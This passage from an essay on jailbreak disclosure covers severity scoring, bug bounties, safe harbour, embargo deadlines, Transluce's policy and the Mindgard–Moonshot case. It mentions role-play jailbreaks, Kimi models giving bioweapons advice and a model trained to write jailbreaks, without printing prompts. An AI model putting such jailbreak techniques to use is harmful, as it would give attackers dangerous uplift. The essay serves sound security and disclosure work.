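Neither scale measures how many companies' models a jailbreak affects, although this determines whom a finder has to warn. 0DIN, a company that pays for such findings, includes it in the jailbreak score described in its *Jailbreak Evaluation*. The score gives a weight of 25% to the share of vendors affected, 15% to the share of models, 30% to the share of subjects the technique can be adapted to, and 30% to a measure called fidelity. In 0DIN's worked example, a technique that affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, adapts to 2 of 3 subjects and averages 80% for fidelity scores 6.95 out of 10. Because the formula doesn't measure uplift, the same technique could score 6.95 there and CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale, so a number in a headline is nearly meaningless unless the headline names the scale.

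A technique also does more damage in some products than in others. Resilient Cyber contrasts a jailbroken customer-service chatbot with a jailbroken model that can act by itself on a company's live systems. Neither scale accounts for what the model has access to, though CNAS comes closer with its depth axis, which records whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or extended agentic work.

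Software security has had the same trouble with CVSS, the rating system Anthropic modelled its own on. CVSS describes a flaw in the abstract, and Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing what to fix by severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and uses a decision process designed to consider more of the context. Another system, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. A version of EPSS for jailbreaks would need data on real misuse, much of which is in developers' own logs.

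### A baseline that keeps moving

Capability gain depends on what else is available on the day of the rating. This is sensible for a single decision, since blocking help that everyone can already get protects nobody. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that today's advanced capability may later become commonplace defensive practice. A rating of zero in 2026 may therefore describe very different abilities from a rating of zero in 2028.

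However, scoring each jailbreak against the previous model can hide a danger that grows over several years. Suppose four companies each release a model slightly more capable than the last, and someone jailbreaks each one. Every jailbreak gets a low score because it gives little uplift over its predecessor, even though the fourth may give a great deal compared with the tools available before the first release.

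The choice of baseline also matters within a single month. According to Tom's Hardware, the forum compares a jailbreak with what attackers can get on both the regular and the black market. If criminals are already selling access to one jailbroken model, a jailbreak of an equally capable rival could score zero, and the rival's developer would have less reason to fix it quickly. If that access were then taken off the market, the rival's jailbreak would score higher.

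Raters can limit these problems by recording the date, the tools they used for comparison, and whether those tools had safeguards on. Also comparing the jailbreak with a fixed older baseline would show the accumulated change. Anthropic's account of the Amazon report names the models it tested, so others could repeat the comparison if they had the report.

### Developers as their own judges

A developer normally has the best evidence about a jailbreak of its own model, because it has the logs, the version of the model without safeguards, and the staff to run comparisons. It also has the most to lose from a high severity score, especially now that a government has taken a model off the market over a jailbreak.

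Anthropic's rule that raters can raise a level but never lower it partly protects against overly optimistic scoring. But it doesn't help at the first step, because a developer that finds no capability gain stops there and never scores the remaining axes. Based on the company's own tests, the Amazon case would have ended there. An outside check is therefore most valuable for capability gain, including tests on harder targets than those in the original report.

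Resilient Cyber expects a scale run by AI companies to face the same doubts as a vulnerability score run by software vendors. It would prefer that an organisation with wider membership take over the work, ideally OWASP, a security nonprofit that is developing a broader rating for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author discloses that he is a founding member of that project. Other founding members include representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several government bodies, so moving the work there would reduce the AI companies' influence but not remove it.

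CNAS would have the government do the assessment. CAISI and the National Security Agency could test a jailbreak on many companies' models without a commercial stake in the result, but an administration that has already ordered a suspension has its own reasons to find that the danger was real. A second team with controlled access to the prompt and the outputs could check the rating, whoever assigns it, and the public could see both teams' results.

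## Reporting a jailbreak privately to its developer

Developers can fix only the jailbreaks they know about, but many testers don't know where to report them. While building FLARE-AI, an open-source tool for reporting AI flaws, Longpre and colleagues found that many researchers were unaware of the reporting channels at OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. Longpre and colleagues partly blame this confusion for the number of jailbreaks that people post on social media.

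### What to put in the report

In the invented example, the tester used role-play to get 62 usable answers out of 100 from Model X. After finding the right channel, the tester has to decide how much to write. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found forms with 7 to 53 fields. People are more likely to finish a short form, but a long one helps the recipient act faster. FLARE-AI has six required fields and up to 30 in total, and reporters see only the ones that fit their case.

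Reporters first answer three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The Model X jailbreak has not caused harm and does not involve such material, but someone with bad intent could use it.

The standard form that Longpre and Appel proposed covers basic facts, such as how to reproduce the flaw and how often it appears. Developers told the FLARE-AI team that they also need to know the model's version and mode, how the tester accessed it, and where the tester was, since local law can matter. For example, people can use Claude through Anthropic's website, its API or another company's product. The safeguards may differ between these, so a report that gives only the model's name could lead engineers to test the wrong system.

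Recipients also want to know whether the tester has published the flaw or is about to, because that affects how urgently they must act. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms included a question about this. On any other form, the tester should add this information, along with the planned publication date and the names of any other developers who have received the report.

### Sending and storing hazardous outputs

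The first message should contain no hazardous material, because it may arrive in a shared inbox or ticketing system that many employees can read. The tester can describe the failure in general terms and ask who should receive the details. The tester can then send that person the prompt and a few sample outputs in an encrypted file, and send the password through a separate channel.

A developer needs many trials to know how often a jailbreak works, but every successful trial creates another hazardous output. In the May 2026 version of its general bug bounty policy, Anthropic tells researchers to exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists. The Model X tester can limit the hazard by having the specialist score each answer and then deleting most of the answers. The developer needs all 100 scores, but two or three answers are probably enough to show how serious the failure is.

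The tester should keep one encrypted copy of those samples offline in case the developer disputes the finding, and set a date for deleting it. Pasting the outputs into another chatbot to summarise them would put another copy on another company's servers.

The biology bounties described below avoid part of this problem by giving testers a fixed set of questions. The company already knows what a correct answer would reveal, and nobody has to invent new questions about weapons.

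Sexual images of children need different treatment, even if a model generated them. Possessing such an image can be a crime whatever the tester's purpose, and so can submitting it as evidence. FLARE-AI therefore stops the normal submission and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities. Of the 12 systems in the survey, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this material, although Google sent researchers to a separate channel for illegal content.

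### Where the developers accept jailbreaks

Public bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, mostly exclude jailbreaks. Anthropic's general programme covers flaws in the company's infrastructure and code. Anthropic asks people to email jailbreaks to a separate address, with enough detail to reproduce them. Google's programme for AI flaws accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack that Google defines, according to Longpre and colleagues, but Google directs reports of content-rule violations elsewhere.

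OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for problems that are not ordinary security flaws. It covers, for example, text that an attacker plants to hijack someone's AI agent, if it works at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, though OpenAI may pay for other flaws that lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Jailbreaks rarely have such a fix, which may be one reason OpenAI excludes them.

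Both companies do pay for universal jailbreaks in biology, through private programmes that testers must apply to join. The table compares the terms in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) with those OpenAI (2026) announced in July. The details of OpenAI's confidentiality agreement come from the April terms of its earlier programme, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
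|---|---|---|
| What earns the top reward | A new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions | A universal jailbreak that defeats a set biosafety challenge; in April this meant five questions |
| Model tested | A free test version with the same safeguards as its latest, most advanced model | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July 2026 |
| Top reward | $35,000, with less for less detailed or accurate answers | $50,000, with smaller awards possible for partial success |
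| What testers must keep secret | Jailbreaks, questions, details of safeguards and models, other testers' identities | Prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| Whether testers may publish a jailbreak | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Not while the agreement covers it |

A tester with a jailbreak in another domain has fewer options. Anthropic opened a channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 when it published its draft severity scale. The security company Gray Swan also runs contests on models from several developers. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 in prize money for the latest contest.

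Rewards for jailbreaks have risen quickly. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in August 2024, and later raised this to $25,000 in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. OpenAI doubled its biology reward to $50,000 in July 2026. But OpenAI's bug bounty for software flaws now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). Someone who can find both jailbreaks and software flaws may therefore earn more from the latter.

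### Do bounties buy silence?

A tester who finds a way to get biological weapons advice from a popular chatbot can collect tens of thousands of dollars, but can't then warn the public. Under the terms of Anthropic's reward programme, the company may use, share or publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely, but participants may reveal only that the programme exists and that they belong to it. Anthropic decides at its sole discretion whether a jailbreak deserves a reward, and a participant who thinks it has underrated a finding can't show that finding to anyone else without permission.

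Much of this secrecy is justified, because it covers prompts and outputs that a careful tester would withhold anyway. If the test questions leaked, people could tailor an attack to them, and success would no longer show that the attack was universal. Details of the classifiers would help attackers too. Joining is voluntary, and someone who signs the agreement for a chance at $35,000 has a reason not to post the jailbreak on X.

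However, none of these reasons justifies permanent secrecy about the basic facts. Once a fix is in place, it would do little harm to say that a tester found a universal jailbreak in a named model and that the developer took five weeks to block it. At present, when a bounty produces no public report, outsiders can't tell whether the testers failed or succeeded but can't say so. The terms allow either company to refuse a request to publish, but they don't show that either has ever done so.

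Confidentiality is harder to defend when it keeps a flaw from other developers. In its general policy, Anthropic promises never to restrict researchers from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. The published terms of its biology bounty contain no such exception, so a participant whose jailbreak also works on a competitor's model needs Anthropic's consent to warn that competitor, even though a universal biology jailbreak is more dangerous than most software bugs. The charge of buying silence is therefore partly fair. Anthropic and OpenAI could answer most of it by letting participants warn other affected developers privately and publish the basic facts after a fixed period.

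### Safe harbour

Researchers who don't take part in the bounties keep their freedom to publish but take on more legal risk. Terms of service often forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and Longpre and Appel warn that a broad reading of such terms can deter people from looking for flaws. A developer could sue the researcher for breach of contract or close their account, which would leave them unable to check whether a fix works.

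Longpre and Appel propose that developers publish rules for testers and promise not to take legal action unless there is evidence that a tester broke the rules. Anthropic's promise is weaker. It applies if the company decides, "in our sole determination", that the researcher made a good-faith effort to follow the policy. It also covers only legal action, so Anthropic could still close the researcher's account.

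It is also unclear whether Anthropic's promise protects jailbreak testers. The policy puts jailbreaks outside the bounty but invites people to report them, and the promise covers research into "vulnerabilities" that follows the policy. OpenAI's July 2024 bug bounty terms were clearer. They explicitly extended safe harbour to research on model issues, even though reports of such issues normally earned no reward. A tester should ask for written confirmation before starting.

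A developer can't fully protect someone who reports a jailbreak, because its promise doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies and can't legalise the possession of illegal images. Anonymous reporting reduces some of the risk, but of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, only those of Anthropic, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database allowed it. Longpre and Appel want developers to let anonymous reporters stay in contact while engineers reproduce and fix the flaw, but an ordinary company email address doesn't support this well.

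### Setting a deadline

A tester can borrow a deadline from software security, where CERT/CC normally allows 45 days and Project Zero 90, or use the 60 days that Transluce chose. If the Model X tester follows the 60-day limit, the report might go like this:

- 1 March: The tester sends the first message, without hazardous material, and says that a public report will follow on 30 April.
- 4 March: The developer acknowledges the message and names a recipient for the encrypted file.
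- 15 March: The developer confirms that it can reproduce the jailbreak.
- 10 April: The developer adds a classifier, and the tester repeats the test, including the two variants of the prompt held back for this purpose.
- 16 April: The tester sends the developer a draft of the public report, so that it can correct errors and point out details that would help an attacker.
- 30 April: The tester publishes the parts that are safe to release.

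If the developer hasn't replied by the second week, the tester should try another address and then a coordinator such as CERT/CC. In the invented example, if the fix fails, the public report still appears on 30 April but leaves out the class of technique.

The reporter and the developer should agree early on what counts as a fix. In the invented example, the retest produced one usable answer in 100 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 5%. An attacker who can try hundreds of times would probably succeed at either 1% or 5%, so the developer may need a much larger retest.

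A deadline can also conflict with the developer's terms. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it confirms in writing that they may do so. It promises to acknowledge reports within three business days but sets no time limit for that confirmation. A researcher who published on day 60 without the confirmation could lose the safe harbour, which depends on following the policy.

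Anthropic's safe harbour also requires reports to be "unconditional" and free of threats. A tester should therefore present the deadline as a rule they apply to every developer, and never link it to payment. This is easier to show if the tester published the rule beforehand.

### Transluce's policy

Transluce published its rules on 27 August 2026. They are meant to be consistent with AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Under requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and follow a disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they find during independent evaluations. Transluce's summary gives no deadline, so other evaluators could presumably choose their own. Even so, a published policy lets outsiders check whether an evaluator treats a company it works with as strictly as one it doesn't.

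#### Security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws

Transluce generally gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities but decides case by case for behavioural flaws. To count as a security vulnerability, a problem must be reproducible and meet three conditions:

- It is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
- Malicious people could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and it would give them meaningful uplift.
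- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

This category includes ordinary software flaws and a small minority of safeguard weaknesses, such as universal jailbreaks and failures involving biological or offensive cyber capabilities. Most other problems with a model's behaviour count as behavioural flaws, including flattery of users, manipulation, hate speech and the sexual grooming of minors.

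The third condition fits jailbreaks poorly because they are rarely fixed completely. A strict reading could exclude some of the universal jailbreaks that Transluce explicitly wants to include. The condition makes more sense if a classifier that blocks most attempts counts as a fix.

For a behavioural flaw, Transluce considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it during an embargo, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. This is sensible for something like flattery, because users can protect themselves once they know about it and an attacker gains little from the disclosure. Grooming is a harder case, because a detailed account could help an abuser. The policy leaves Transluce free to give advance notice in such cases too.

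#### The 60-day limit and its exceptions

Transluce will generally not delay publication of a security vulnerability in a publicly available system by more than 60 days after notifying the developer, and it can publish sooner. A longer delay requires mutual agreement and a good-faith effort by the developer to fix the problem, so a company can't gain time by ignoring the report.

The policy has five exceptions, which affect what Transluce reveals, to whom and when:

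1. Transluce may withhold hazardous information, such as details that would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and may give developers more detail than the public.
2. It may keep back some attack prompts so that it can test whether a fix works on examples the developer hasn't seen.
3. It may give no advance notice to a developer that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with safe harbour, or that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers.
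4. It may sign a non-disclosure agreement or other binding terms to get special access to a system, and those terms may override the policy.
5. It may remove sensitive personal information that it came across during the evaluation.

The third exception protects Transluce's staff and gives developers a reason to offer safe harbour. But advance notice also protects the public, who have no say in how a developer treats researchers. If a hostile company's model has a universal jailbreak, Transluce could pass the report through a coordinator. At a minimum, it could use the first exception to keep the prompt out of its public report.

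The fourth exception could weaken the 60-day deadline most, because evaluators may need a developer's cooperation for their deepest tests, and the developer can ask for secrecy in return. Transluce promises to follow the spirit of its policy as far as an agreement allows. It could protect the deadline better by refusing any agreement that bars it from saying publicly that a serious flaw exists.

### When a jailbreak affects several developers

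When a jailbreak may work on several companies' models, the finder usually has to warn each company. Checking which models are affected can violate more companies' terms of service, and every successful test creates more hazardous output. The Model X tester could try a few harmless questions that other models also refuse, or describe the technique to the other developers and let them test their own systems.

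Every additional recipient raises the risk of a leak. If each developer independently has a 3% chance of leaking the prompt, telling ten developers instead of one raises the chance of at least one leak from 3% to 26%. It is safer to send the prompt only to developers whose models are probably vulnerable and to tell the others only the class of technique. Transluce allows itself to share details with other developers that may be affected and with companies that host their models. The developers should all work towards one publication date, because an early announcement by one could expose users of models that haven't been fixed yet.

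With FLARE-AI, a reporter can fill in one form and send it to several developers, security agencies and databases at once in a machine-readable format. The tool stores nothing centrally, and reporters can also download the report and send it themselves. When a report names a model, the tool automatically adds the relevant developers, coordinators and incident databases to the list of recipients. Incident databases often publish what they receive, so anyone reporting an unfixed jailbreak should check that list.

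Longpre and Appel propose an AI Disclosure Coordination Center that would receive reports and pass them to everyone who could help with a fix, including model developers, hosting services, companies that build products on the model, and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, it would also set the length of the embargo and handle requests to extend it. Individual testers would no longer have to make decisions they are badly placed to make, such as whether one company's slow progress justifies leaving another company's users uninformed.

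Longpre and colleagues warn that any central store of unpatched flaws could attract attackers, which is a good argument for their design, a tool that only forwards reports. But such a tool can't settle disputes over dates or detect when two testers have found the same jailbreak. A centre could do both while storing only summaries, leaving the prompts and outputs with the developers and the finder.

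Neither proposal has much evidence behind it yet. The FLARE-AI team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and had security researchers try early versions on real flaws, but has not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes. Most of the organisations were North American or European, and none of the seven AI developers among them was Chinese. In 2026, a report to a Chinese developer went badly without an established contact.

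### Mindgard and Moonshot

In July 2026, the British security firm Mindgard jailbroke two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. Both gave advice on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations. The dates below come from bdnews24's *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), which relays a BBC report and gives Mindgard's account of its contacts with Moonshot.

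Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and wrote again a week later, but got no answer. On 12 September, 47 days after the first email, it published its findings in a blog post. The BBC approached Moonshot for comment that month, and the company contacted Mindgard only after that. By the end of September, Moonshot was conducting an internal review and in discussions with Mindgard.

Moonshot told the BBC it welcomed outside scrutiny. In an email to Mindgard, it said its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal tests. According to Wolman's *Dangerous security breach* (2026), a Hebrew report on the news site ynet, Moonshot also criticised the decision to publish, which Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, defended.

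A model can refuse nearly every direct request for weapons advice and still answer one when jailbroken, so the refusal rate doesn't rebut Mindgard's finding. The relevant figure is how often the model refuses when someone uses Mindgard's technique. Moonshot could more reasonably have questioned how serious the finding was, because the researchers showed that the safeguards failed but not how much uplift the answers gave. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* reports that they did not establish whether the advice would work.

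Mindgard waited slightly longer than CERT/CC's usual 45 days and stayed within Transluce's 60-day maximum. Project Zero would normally have waited longer. After almost seven weeks without a reply, it was reasonable to tell the public that the models had failed. But two emails were too little effort for a finding about biological weapons, since emails can easily get lost or overlooked. Neither bdnews24 nor Mint mentions an attempt to reach Moonshot through a coordinator, which would have been a sensible next step.

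Whether Mindgard was right to publish also depends on what it left out. Both news reports name the models and the subjects of the advice, but they describe the technique only as a set of complex instructions and don't include any prompts or answers. They don't say which details Mindgard withheld from its own post.

Mindgard believed that a jailbroken Kimi K2.6 could also let hackers run code on the computers connected to it and reach the internet from there. Waiting longer might have helped more with this part of the finding than with the other, because Moonshot could close off that route on its own servers. But Kimi is an open-weight model, so an embargo would have done nothing for the copies already downloaded.

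## Flaws that cannot be fixed

Coordinated disclosure is designed for flaws that somebody can fix before the embargo ends. If no fix is possible, a deadline pressures a company that can't meet it, and the jailbreak is about as dangerous when the embargo ends as when it began. The finder then needs some other reason to publish on a particular date, or to publish at all.

### Why a fix may be impossible

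The simplest case is an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The developer can release a safer version, but nobody has to install it, and someone who wants dangerous help has reason to keep the old one. Users can also bypass the safeguards without a jailbreak by retraining their own copy until it stops refusing.

Before releasing a model, a developer can plan for flaws that cannot be fixed later. Dataconomy (2025) reports that OpenAI put its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b through "worst-case fine-tuning" in biology and cybersecurity, and judged that it stayed below the company's high-risk thresholds. It also reports that Pliny the Liberator later announced he had bypassed the model's safeguards. Such a test estimates how much harm the model could do without its safeguards. It is more valuable than any later embargo because the developer can still decide not to release the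 model.

Other techniques, such as those that exploit the conflict between following instructions and refusing them, work on most models because of how developers build them. In June 2026, almost three years after *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) described a class of attacks, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had ever dealt with them, though he thought the company's work on classifiers looked relevant. An embargo on that paper until every developer had solved the problem might still be in force, and outside researchers would have been unable to work on a defence during those years.

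A partial fix is harder to recognise, because the developer may believe the problem is solved. Suppose a new classifier always blocks the wording in the report but misses one rewording in 1,000. If each attempt is independent, an attacker has an 18% chance of getting through in 200 attempts and an 86% chance in 2,000. The classifier still helps protect a hosted model, because the developer can notice the failed attempts and close the account. But the original prompt remains a good starting point for rewordings, so the finder shouldn't treat it as harmless just because it no longer works.

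### The Megamos car immobiliser

Megamos Crypto, a chip in car keys, had a flaw of this kind. The chip identifies itself to the car by radio, and an immobiliser stops the engine from starting if the right chip isn't there. According to The Independent's *Car-hacking scandal*, 26 car makers used the system.

In 2012 Verdult, Garcia and Ege found several weaknesses in Megamos Crypto and worked out three attacks. They say in *Dismantling Megamos Crypto* (2015) that they told the manufacturer that November, about nine months before the conference where they planned to present the work. Six months' notice was enough under the Dutch government's guideline, according to the technology magazine Computable.

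The warning went to the chip maker, but the flaw was also in other companies' products. According to Communications of the ACM, the French company Thales designed the algorithm, the Swiss firm EM Microelectronic put it on a chip, and Delphi built the chip into an immobiliser that it sold to Volkswagen and others. EM reacted slowly. Volkswagen learned of the planned paper only on 23 May 2013, less than three months before the conference.

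York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al*, a summary of the court case, faults the researchers for telling Volkswagen so late. They had followed the usual practice of notifying the flawed part's manufacturer, but Volkswagen, which had the most cars at risk, still had little time to prepare.

Volkswagen asked the researchers to redact the paper, and they refused. Volkswagen then went to the High Court in London, which it could do because Garcia had moved to the University of Birmingham in February. On 25 June the judge granted an interim injunction, a temporary order lasting until a full trial. As York University explains, he thought that Thales or Volkswagen would probably win a claim for misuse of confidential information. The researchers had worked out the algorithm from a commercial tool for programming car keys, and there were doubts about whether the tool's makers had obtained the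 algorithm legitimately. The judge recognised the value of academic free speech but weighed this against "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars".

The order covered only key sections of the paper, but the researchers withdrew all of it. Verdult still spoke at the conference, without discussing the flaw.

A Dutch court had decided a similar case the other way in 2008. The chip maker NXP sued researchers from the same Dutch group to stop a paper on the Mifare Classic, a chip used in public transport cards in the Netherlands and London. The judge held that freedom of expression protected the paper and that the researchers had been careful in how they told NXP. So the outcome of the Megamos case may have depended on where one of the paper's authors lived.

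The lawyers negotiated for a long time without making progress. In autumn 2014 the two sides met informally in London, and Volkswagen agreed to publication if the researchers removed one sentence. The paper appeared in August 2015.

#### What the delay achieved

By 2015 Verdult and colleagues understood that measures existed against two of the three attacks, both of which exploited badly configured chips, but they don't say when those measures were introduced. EM had known about the flaws since November 2012, so it may have acted before the original conference or needed the extra two years.

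The delay could not give manufacturers a way to fix existing cars against the remaining attack, which exploits the design of the cipher itself. Only a complete redesign would remove the weakness. The Independent reported that new key chips and matching equipment in the cars could cost manufacturers millions.

The delay also harmed drivers. One of the attacks works only if the chip's memory is unlocked, and the paper explains that owners with a compatible reader can lock it themselves, but this advice appeared two years late. Few drivers own such a reader, though garages might have offered the service. Meanwhile, people went on buying affected cars without knowing how weak the immobiliser was. The researchers are partly responsible, since they could have published a redacted version in 2013.

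It is unclear whether secrecy prevented any thefts. The researchers began the project after Dutch police told them cars were disappearing and nobody could explain how, so some thieves may already have had a working method. The Independent reports that four in ten car thefts in London involved electronic hacking, but that figure covers every hacking method and every kind of immobiliser, so it doesn't show that thieves were using the Megamos flaws or that publication made thefts more common.

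#### What the cut achieved

The missing sentence described one part of the chip's calculations. Bart Jacobs, who led the research group in Nijmegen, told Computable that leaving it out made the whole algorithm harder to reconstruct for misuse without affecting the science. He was defending a compromise his own side had made, and nobody seems to have measured how much harder reconstruction became. A skilled attacker could presumably still have extracted the algorithm from the key-programming tool, as the researchers had. The omission was more of an obstacle to people who could follow a published description but couldn't extract the algorithm themselves.

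The published paper still says it describes the cipher "in full detail", so a reader who trusted that phrase would not know anything was missing. A note about the omission would have helped honest readers who tried to reproduce the work and failed.

If cutting one sentence was enough in 2014, it might also have been enough in 2013. Jacobs regretted the time, money and effort wasted on the dispute, and said it did not encourage reporting flaws only to a manufacturer. Lawsuits like this one can lead researchers to publish before telling the company.

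### Four ways to handle an unfixable jailbreak

#### Permanent silence

Never telling the public about a flaw makes the most sense when nobody could use a warning to protect themselves. Suppose a widely downloaded open-weight model gives correct instructions for a biological weapon, but only in response to a technique that took specialists months to find. Ordinary users can't reduce the danger by changing their behaviour, and an announcement would tell attackers which model to download. Transluce's exception for hazardous information specifically mentions open-weight models.

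Even then, the finder should tell the developer, who may be about to release another model with the same weakness. The finder should also set a date to review the decision to stay silent. Someone else may publish the technique, or newer models may offer the same help without a jailbreak, and secrecy would then no longer protect anyone.

#### A warning without the method

A warning is useful if people can act on it. A business can choose a different model, and a regulator can ask the developer how it tested the safeguards. In the Megamos case, a driver who knew the immobiliser was weak could have bought a steering-wheel lock without understanding the cipher. Volkswagen's lawsuit accidentally provided part of this warning, because the public ruling revealed to drivers, and to thieves, that the paper described a real weakness.

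Some people who find a jailbreak announce it but promise to keep the method secret only for a while. Pliny the Liberator did this in July 2026, when he said he had a universal jailbreak. This is his own claim, and customers can't judge such claims without supporting detail.

A temporary delay helps only if somebody uses the time. If developers know no more than the public, waiting three months mostly postpones the harm by three months. It is better to end the delay when something specific happens, such as the release of a safer model, than on an arbitrary date.

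#### Notice to hosting companies and deployers

Many people use open-weight models through companies that host them or businesses that build products on them. Both can put their own classifier around the model. Hosting companies that knew about the Kimi jailbreak, for example, could have added filters during the 47 days that Mindgard waited for an answer from Moonshot.

This option can protect many users without making anything public. It doesn't stop people who run their own copies, although running the largest models takes expensive hardware and some skill. The finder should contact the main hosts directly, because a warning to the developer may not reach them. EM knew about the Megamos flaw, for example, but Volkswagen still didn't get much time. To limit leaks, the developer could give hosts a trained classifier and a general description of the technique, but not the prompt.

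#### Full publication

The best argument for publishing everything is that the details help defenders and give attackers little they can use. A flaw in older iPhones nearly fits that description. In June 2026 the security firm Paradigm Shift published a full description and working attack code for a flaw in Apple's A12 and A13 chips, which are in the iPhone XS, XR and 11. Letem světem Applem's *Bezpečnostní noční můra pro Apple* (2026) explains that no software update can repair it, because the flaw is in the hardware and the phone's first start-up code is fixed at the factory. The firm told Apple in advance and worked with it on the publication.

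Several things limited the danger. The Ukrainian news site RBC-Ukraine, citing TechCrunch, reports that an attacker must have the phone in hand and connect a cable, and must exploit further flaws to reach all the encrypted data. Companies that unlock phones for the police probably had similar methods already. The news also gave owners a reason to replace their phones, which RBC-Ukraine describes as the only effective protection. But Paradigm Shift makes hacking tools for government agencies, so it also had a commercial reason to demonstrate its skills.

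Chawake (2026), in *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline*, reported on 27 July that a judge had ordered the code's removal in a lawsuit that accuses a researcher of stealing trade secrets. Unlike the Megamos injunction, which came before publication, this order came more than a month after the code was published, when anyone who wanted it had had plenty of time to copy it.

Jailbreak prompts rarely meet the same conditions, since anyone who reads one can easily try it. The nearest equivalent is a prompt for an old open-weight model whose dangerous answers add nothing to what people can easily find elsewhere. Other researchers could use the prompt to study why the safeguards failed. Before publishing it, the finder would have to check that it doesn't work on newer or more capable models, including hosted ones.

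### When the next release can be fixed

An unfixable flaw in one version may be easy to avoid in the next. Apple's A14 and later chips are immune to the iPhone attack. Verdult and colleagues estimated that a better immobiliser chip would add at most a dollar to the cost of a car that could sell for over $50,000. Manufacturers could not cheaply repair cars already on the road, but they could stop selling new ones with the same weakness.

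A planned model release gives the embargo an end point again. Suppose a developer plans to release a new open-weight model in four months, and a tester finds a universal jailbreak in the current one. The tester sends the developer the prompt at once, keeps a few variants for checking the new model, and agrees to hold back the public warning until the release. This is longer than the usual 60 days, but it allows time to test the new model. Testing has to finish before the release because the new model, like the old one, cannot be recalled afterwards. If the jailbreak still works, the developer should postpone the release. If the new model refuses, the tester has a strong reason to publish the claim and the success rate before people start building on it.

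Permanent silence is much harder to defend in this situation. A developer who knows the public will never hear about the flaw can release another model with it without losing any customers. A warning also becomes more useful, because businesses can learn from it which version to move to. Hosting companies can replace the old model as well as filter it.

The case for publishing the prompt improves much less, because copies of the old model still respond to it and may become more attractive to attackers once the new model is better defended. Publishing just before the new release would be especially careless, since a short wait would give honest users a safer model to switch to. The prompt should stay private for as long as the old model gives meaningful uplift, which could be well after its developer stops supporting it.

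When a technique works on most models, there is good reason to share the class of technique privately with all developers, even while nobody has a complete fix. Some developer is nearly always preparing a new release, and each can test its next model against the technique before the public gets it.

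## Withholding prompts and outputs in research papers

Scientists normally publish enough detail for others to repeat their work, but a jailbreak paper that does so gives readers a working jailbreak. In 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* released code for automatically generating strings of text that got models to answer forbidden requests. Anyone could check the result, and hiding particular strings would have achieved little because people could use the code to make more. Several papers from 2026 withhold prompts or answers instead, which makes it harder for readers to check the results.

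### Redacted examples and general descriptions

The simplest method is to print an example with part of it removed. *REPRO* (2026), a paper on improving jailbreak prompts automatically, shows attacks as patterns with a placeholder where the harmful request would go. It also prints one complete attack with the model's answer, to show that the attacks produce harmful content and not just output that is wrongly scored as harmful. Readers can check whether the patterns are new, but they can't tell whether the complete example is typical, because the researchers chose it.

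A placeholder may also hide the harmful request but leave the wording around it visible. An attacker already knows what to ask for and needs that wording, so a detailed pattern can be nearly as useful as a complete prompt.

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) prints two harmful requests with shortened answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, but not the jailbreaks that produced them. The researchers sent the full transcripts privately to the companies. Readers can see what kind of request got through, but have to trust that the omitted parts of the answers were accurate enough to be dangerous.

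*ADVERSA*, a March 2026 paper by Harry Owiredu-Ashley, leaves out the prompts that worked and the descriptions of two of the five harmful tasks he tested. Readers can still examine his method, scoring rules and scores. They can also write their own prompts of the classes he names, but if those fail, his may still have worked.

The paper also announces the release of the attacker, a language model that Owiredu-Ashley trained to write jailbreak prompts without refusing. Anyone with that model can generate new prompts, so withholding the prompts that worked gives less protection than it seems to. Under the cost-benefit formula, releasing the attacker model needs a separate decision, probably a stricter one than for the prompts.

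Withholding prompts may offer little protection if a paper explains every step of its method. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) presents a system that turns published descriptions of jailbreaks into working attacks, and acknowledges that this may make misuse easier.

Owiredu-Ashley offers the full material to researchers who want to replicate his work, and summaries of the two hidden tasks to "verified AI safety researchers". He doesn't explain how he verifies them. His offer depends on one person continuing to answer email, whereas a committee and an endowment support IBBIS's tiers.

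### Harmless questions and scores

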